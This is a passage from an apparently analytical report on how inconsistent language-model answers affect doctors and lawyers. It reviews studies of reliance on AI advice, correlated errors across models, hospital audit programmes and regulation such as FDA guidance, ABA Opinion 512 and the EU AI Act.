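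A lawyer who splits a question about a clause into parts has to choose the right parts, and separate questions can miss how they interact. In a non-compete clause, for example, a wide region may be acceptable only because the term is short. Splitting the question can also reverse the verdict. Suppose the clause is enforceable only if it passes three tests, and the model finds each one satisfied in 70% of runs, independently of the others. If asked for a full memo, the model would find the clause enforceable in only $0.7^3$, or 34%, of runs. If the lawyer asked about each test separately and took the most common answer each time, she would conclude that the clause was enforceable.

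Some evidence supports dividing the work between models. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports simulated consultations in which patients' biased accounts made six models' diagnoses less accurate. Changing the prompt or the temperature helped little, but pairing a conversational model with a reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy. The improvement may have come more from the reasoning model's ability than from dividing the work.

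### How people use several answers

Disagreement between answers helps only if the reader responds to it sensibly. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman had 19 people at a university read both a single GPT-4 answer and sets of ten answers to the same question. Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily have missed one. Some participants checked the ten answers against one another, but one took differing answers about who invented the light bulb as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable".

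*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) found that inconsistent answers lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information, most clearly when they read two passages. A professional may therefore benefit from reading just one more answer.

In a larger experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 260 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. The advisers were simple statistical models that were right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Final predictions were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. For income, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers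 and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one.

The table shows what people in the three-adviser groups did when the majority of advisers contradicted their first prediction.

| | Switched to correct advice, all three agreed | Switched to correct advice, one dissented | Kept a correct answer, all three were wrong | Kept a correct answer, two were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
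| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Second date | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissent made people much better at resisting wrong advice but also more likely to reject correct advice. When five advisers split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

People don't always respond to disagreement, however. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the effect of showing people the separate assessments behind an AI system's advice, such as one based on images. They followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement didn't change their decisions. A professional who repeats a question should therefore decide beforehand what to do if the answers conflict, such as calling a colleague.

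### Asking a second model

Asking a model from another developer the same question can reveal an error or an unstable verdict specific to the first model. The professional then has another set of answers to read, and may be sending a patient's or client's details to another company. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even from different developers, so using the two best models available doesn't avoid shared errors.

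Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so matching answers are wrong about 6% of the time (4/68). If they are instead both wrong on 12% of questions, both are right on 72%, and matching answers are wrong about 14% of the time (12/84).

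Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception common in that text can appear in all of them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also suggests similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes of shared errors. On 568 forecasting questions, it found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because any sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

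*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models, since some questions are hard for all of them. This matters for explaining why models share errors. But a doctor weighing two matching answers has the same problem, that both could be wrong, whether the models learned the same misconception or both found the question hard.

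A professional who compares answers from different models has a reason to investigate when they disagree. Their agreement gives her some extra evidence, but less than agreement between two independent experts would.

### A warning light based on three models

A randomised trial from Lahore, posted in June 2026, tested whether ratings from several models could help doctors decide when to distrust advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked through six vignettes and could choose to read a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

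The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 95% and 60% would average 85% and turn the light red.

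Reviewers graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the 2025 Lahore trial, which used an older model, flawed advice had lowered scores by about 14 points. The new result is good evidence that the warnings helped in this setting, but the benefit could be slight or large.

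The treatment group got both warnings, so the trial can't show whether the traffic light helped or whether a reminder of ChatGPT's error rate would have been enough. A third group that saw only the reminder would have separated the two effects.

The result also averages over cases with sound and flawed advice. If the warnings made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, they raised scores on the flawed ones by about 15 points. If they led physicians to reject some correct advice, lowering scores on the sound cases by 5 points, the gain on the flawed ones was about 20. The overall score would be the same either way, and it doesn't show how often the light was right.

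The light may work less well on a model's own mistakes. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, and other models may spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three models would make the same mistake, they will probably rate the wrong advice highly.

### Warnings that also reduce reliance on correct answers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. They asked 400 US adults to answer two difficult logic questions from the law-school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers supplied correct and wrong advice on the logic questions equally often.

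One group saw ordinary advice. The other groups saw advice with a standing reminder to verify the information, with highlights on words the model had generated with low confidence, or without the final answer, which participants had to work out from the argument. The table covers logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
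|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Final answer removed | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and removing the answer seem to have made people more sceptical of all advice, although the drops in the first column aren't statistically significant. The same trade-off was clearer with the jars, where removing the final figure raised the share of people who ignored bad estimates from 15% to 43% but lowered the share who moved towards better ones from 91% to 67%.

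Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. In the logic results, highlighting prevents 18 mistakes per 100 pieces of wrong advice and causes 14 per 100 pieces of correct advice, so it prevents more mistakes than it causes only if the advice is wrong in at least 44% of disagreements. That may be true for a specialist who disagrees with a model in her own field, but probably not for a beginner using a good model.

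The reminder to verify was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following correct and wrong advice, and it did so only on the logic questions. Bo, Wan and Anderson warn that people may learn to ignore a message they see every time. The experiment had four questions, too few to test this.

### Recording one's own judgement first

Before reading the model's answer, a doctor can write down her own conclusion, her main reason for it and how sure she is. This takes a minute or two and gives her something to compare with the answer. If she then changes her mind, she can check whether the answer contained a fact she had missed or just a well-written argument. The check won't help if she and the model make the same mistake.

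Professionals who decide before seeing an AI's answer still seem to benefit from it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis over conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion. But deciding first is weak protection on its own. In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, all participants committed to an answer first, yet those who saw ordinary advice still adopted wrong advice 56% of the time when it contradicted their answer.

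A written disagreement could also have legal consequences. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who overrides the model therefore has good reason to record why.

### Opening the sources

Looking up a cited source can show that it doesn't exist, says something else or concerns a different kind of patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors check sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw answers and sources from CORA, a tool that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

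Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 correct ones. Their judgements of the sources helped predict whether CORA was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others.

When physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept theirs in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign the level of support at random, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

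Professionals should therefore search a source for anything that counts against the answer, such as an exception or a later revision. This can take longer than the other checks, and it still covers only the sources that one run happened to cite. The clinician with the anticoagulation question might open the sources behind a "restart" answer and find sound studies that support restarting. If she had read one of the other two answers, she might have found equally sound studies that support waiting.

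## Validation by institutions and the rules that bear on it

A doctor who asks a model the same question twice can check whether its answers agree for one patient on one day. She sees too few similar patients to learn how often the tool's answers conflict, and she can't stop the vendor from replacing the model overnight. Her hospital can deal with both problems because it negotiates the contract, chooses the prompt that staff send and keeps the patients' records.

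### A programme for one hospital

The table sets out a programme for a hypothetical hospital that wants a chest-pain tool for its emergency department. Several steps follow advice from the health-care law firm Hall Render, whose *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) covers local validation, output review, version control and notice of updates.

| Procedure | Owner | Trigger |
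|---|---|---|
| Run a consistency audit on the hospital's own cases | A senior emergency doctor who did not choose the tool | Before signing the contract |
| Fix the model version and the prompt template | Chief information officer | Signing the contract, and any later request to change either |
| Log the prompt, version, verdict and doctor's decision | Clinical informatics team | Every use |
| Repeat the audit | Clinical informatics team | Any change to the model, template or source documents, or an alarm from a nightly check |
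| Review overrides | Patient-safety officer | Every month |
| Compare verdicts with outcomes | Quality department | Every quarter, and after any serious incident |

The hospital should run the first audit while it can still withdraw from the deal. It can then run the tool on live patients for a few weeks with its verdicts hidden from their doctors (shadow deployment). This exposes the tool to the abbreviations and gaps in real notes, which vignettes may lack.

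A fixed template for the question stops two doctors from getting different verdicts because one wrote "should I admit?" and the other "can he go home?". But if the hospital happened to choose a wording that reverses the tool's usual verdict, every doctor would get the reversed one. The hospital should test several templates and adopt one whose verdicts match those of most of the others. Doctors will still describe their patients differently, so a template removes only some of the variation caused by wording.

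Logs can reveal conflicts that no single user would see. If the law firm with the two non-compete memos had logged its associates' questions, a search for the clause would have found both memos, and the supervising partner would have known that the tool could produce a memo supporting either side.

Vendors can change a model without telling their customers, so the hospital also needs a small nightly test. Suppose the test submits 50 reference cases once each, and on each case the tool departs from its usual verdict 2% of the time. Even if the model hasn't changed, at least one verdict will differ on 64% of nights ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). An alarm that requires five or more differences would go off by chance only about once a year. If an update reversed the usual verdict on five of the 50 cases, and the new verdicts were as steady as the old, the alarm would go off the first night about 96% of the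 time. A smaller change could take much longer to detect.

Comparing how often doctors override the tool with how often it contradicts itself shows whether they are catching its inconsistency. Suppose the tool recommends admission 70% of the time and discharge 30% of the time for patients whom doctors ought to treat alike. To treat them alike, doctors would have to override at least 30% of its recommendations. If they override only 5%, at least 25 in every 100 of these patients go home on a recommendation that another run would probably have reversed. The override rate alone wouldn't reveal this, because 5% could also mean that the tool is nearly always right.

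Of the items in the table, only patient outcomes can reveal that a tool is consistently wrong. But outcomes are known late, and only for the treatment each patient received. The quality department can find out which discharged patients came back with a heart attack, but not which admitted patients would have been fine at home.

### Rules that ask a professional to check the answer

Most existing rules rely on a person to read the answer and judge it. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional review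 the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The last criterion targets overreliance, and the guidance names automation bias as a reason for it. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), developers should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion because the doctor wouldn't have time for a review, so the chest-pain tool would probably count as a device.

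A tool that advises on restarting a blood thinner after an ulcer might be exempt. Its developer could follow all of these recommendations without ever repeating or rewording a prompt. A tool that gives opposite verdicts on equivalent prompts could therefore still meet the criterion, which concerns only whether a doctor can examine the reasons for one answer.

The guidance has also become more lenient towards tools that recommend a single option. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, explain that the 2022 version treated such tools as devices. Under the 2026 version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome much of the revision but question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. If a tool given the same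 case recommends "restart" on four runs and "wait" on two, its developer will find it harder to maintain that only one option is appropriate. But the guidance doesn't call for repeated runs, and a developer that considers its tool exempt doesn't submit it for review.

Some lawyers think the FDA worries too much about automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the agency still cites only one article to support its concern, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. This criticism of the citation is fair, but the trials in Lahore and the mammography experiment are more recent evidence that the concern is justified.

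Lawyers have a similar duty to check. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI tool can and can't do, and that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules of conduct. The closest it comes to a testing rule is an example in which a lawyer uses a tool to summarize contracts. If the lawyer has checked the tool by hand on a smaller set of contracts and found it accurate, they don't necessarily have to check every summary in the full set. The lawyer would have to run some contracts more than once for that test to reveal inconsistent answers. The opinion could support a duty to repeat runs, since inconsistency is one of a tool's limitations, but an ordinary reader would take it as advice to check the content.

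Court rules mostly concern content too. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the claims. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against a traditional source. In 2025 California's court system adopted a rule that courts allowing generative AI must have a policy requiring judges and staff who use it to take reasonable steps to verify its output. These rules are a good response to the invented citations in the sanctions cases, but either of the two non-compete memos could satisfy all of them.

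Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard or reverse that output. In the experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, a standing reminder to verify improved people's judgement on logic questions but not on estimates. Article 14 may make doctors more careful, but they couldn't learn from a warning about overreliance that a tool had changed its verdict, or which of two fluent answers to distrust.

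### Rules that ask someone to test the tool

The FDA has considered tests that would detect such a tool. In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency asks how it should evaluate devices that can produce different outputs from similar prompts. The approach being considered resembles the way medicine assesses doctors. A device would first be given standard tests and then be evaluated on real or realistic cases.

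Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements of the examination. One, "robustness, reliability, reproducibility", covers repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations. A developer who ran these tests would find out whether its tool gave opposite verdicts to equivalent prompts. The tests would apply to the product as users receive it, including its prompt and safeguards, and the developer could repeat them after each change. The FDA is also considering whether independent organisations could run some of them.

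None of this is binding yet. The FDA's discussion paper is not draft guidance, and comments on it closed on 19 October 2026, the day the American Hospital Association sent its recommendations, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could be months or years away and that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. A tool exempt from device regulation would not have to undergo the examination.

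Even a device that took the test would need a pass mark. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper doesn't discuss how developers should derive acceptance criteria for products whose output varies. One option in the paper, quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), is to compare a device with "a median clinician in practice". If that comparison used only average accuracy, a tool that gave inconsistent answers could pass. A better check of consistency would compare how often two runs of the tool conflict and how often two clinicians do.

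The FDA has little experience with medical devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics describes a narrow language-model product, UpDoc, that the agency cleared in December 2025. The two accounts may differ over what counts as regulated use of generative AI, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. That design is a way to limit instability, because the model handles the conversation while ordinary software determines the treatment.

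Hospital accreditors assess the organisation that uses the tools. The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether they can validate it locally, name the people responsible for monitoring it, and test its quality regularly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, lists regular bias audits among the recommendations.

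In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this guidance. Two months later Hackensack Meridian Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, became the first to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The certificate is evidence of sound management, but the programme doesn't evaluate individual AI products, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A certified hospital could therefore use a tool that reverses its verdict when a prompt is repeated or reworded. The hospital's monitoring might catch the problem if it included such prompts.

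Jeffries (2026) reports in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* that the American College of Radiology announced the programme on 2 December 2026. It will assess how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027.

Hospitals that read published studies before buying a tool depend on what the researchers disclose. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for medical studies of language models, calls for details such as the model version, the prompts and the settings that control randomness. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a shorter checklist from 2024, covers how researchers handled randomness, including how many times they submitted each prompt and how they combined the results. Neither can require researchers to repeat or reword a prompt, because reporting guidelines govern what researchers disclose, not how they conduct a study. But if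 the disclosures show that every accuracy figure comes from one run of one wording, a buyer can tell that the study has no evidence on whether answers stay consistent when a prompt is repeated or reworded.

In law, the closest thing to a testing rule is a stalled proposal, Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It would apply when a party offers AI output in court as something like an expert's opinion, but without an expert. Under the wording given in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the judge would have to find that the output meets the same standard as expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* describes the committee's example, an AI report in a malpractice case that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis.

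The proposed wording doesn't mention repeated runs, but the other side would have a strong reason to try them. If the doctor's lawyers submitted the same records 20 times and got "no missed diagnosis" on eight runs, they could argue that the method was unreliable. They would need access to the same version of the tool. The party that relied on the report might also have tried several wordings before choosing one, and a judge could ask for a record of those attempts. The rule would still not affect the memo a lawyer reads before advising a client, because nobody offers that memo as evidence.

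After a public comment period that ended in February 2026, the committee decided in May not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. It also reports that the American Bar Association opposes the rule, arguing that existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The association may be right that judges can already demand such tests, but an explicit rule would make them more likely to do so.

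The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general duty to test. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A regulator could read this as requiring stable verdicts on equivalent prompts. A provider could argue more narrowly that a tool with 85% accuracy every month performs consistently, even if its verdicts on individual patients change from run to run. The article sets no test or limit, so its effect will depend on technical standards and how regulators apply them.

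The Act's high-risk category also leaves out many of the tools in question. It covers AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, and systems that courts use to research the law and apply it to facts. A private law firm's research tool would not normally qualify. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for systems used by courts and in August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest. The dates that apply to courts and hospitals therefore depend on the amended text.

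### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is the most obvious objection to a rule that every institution must audit its tools. An audit of 40 cases, each with five equivalent wordings and a control, has 240 prompts. Two clinicians would each have to check all of them, which would take each clinician eight hours at two minutes a prompt. Running every prompt 20 times would produce 4,800 answers and cost $240 at an assumed five cents an answer. One audit is affordable, but a hospital with 30 tools that each change four times a year would need 120 audits a year to check every change.

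The clinicians only have to do most of their work once, because the hospital can reuse the prompts until medical practice changes. A rural clinic may still be unable to afford even one audit for each tool. Clinics could share the cost of an independent tester, which is one reason to support the FDA's idea of using outside organisations. A shared test would also let buyers compare products.

Models also change quickly, so by the time a formal review ends, nobody may be using the version it examined. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to developers and so has a stake in the outcome, makes this argument against heavy testing before sale. It describes such testing as a snapshot of one version and says it can bankrupt a company. It would prefer lighter tests at first and continuous monitoring afterwards. The point about snapshots is sound, but it supports small, frequent tests, such as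 the nightly check, rather than no testing. Lenz doubts that the FDA would accept Innolitics's proposal in practice, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to let later monitoring make up for weaker evidence before sale.

Frequent testing usually requires a language model to judge the answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that such judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but that their reliability varied widely between tasks. The hospital would therefore have to test the judge too, which adds to the cost. If the vendor allows it, the hospital could also keep the old model version until the new one passes, but patients would then wait longer for any improvements.

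A compulsory test also gives developers a reason to train for it. If the prompts are public, a model can learn to give matching verdicts on them and remain unstable on everything else. The FDA's paper describes a similar problem with public benchmarks, whose questions can end up in a model's training data. Testers can publish their method but keep the cases secret and replace some of them each year. Sharing a test brings savings but makes secrecy harder, because a test that hundreds of clinics use is more likely to leak than one hospital's private cases. Control versions would catch a tool that had learned to ignore the facts.

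Hospitals may also resist audits because of the legal risk. If an audit finds a 15% flip rate, a patient's lawyer could use the finding to argue that the hospital knew about the problem. The *JAMA* commentary lists confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent bodies, and lawmakers could protect audit results in a similar way to avoid discouraging honest testing. But full secrecy would keep the results from other hospitals considering the same tool.

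These objections are stronger against a legal limit on flip rates than against a duty to test and disclose. A legal limit would ignore how serious each kind of flip is unless regulators set a separate limit for each kind of decision. If vendors had to disclose their counts for repeated, reworded and control prompts, buyers could judge the seriousness themselves. A hospital could then apply its own strict limits, while a law firm might accept a tool that gave inconsistent answers to close questions, as long as its lawyers knew which questions those were.
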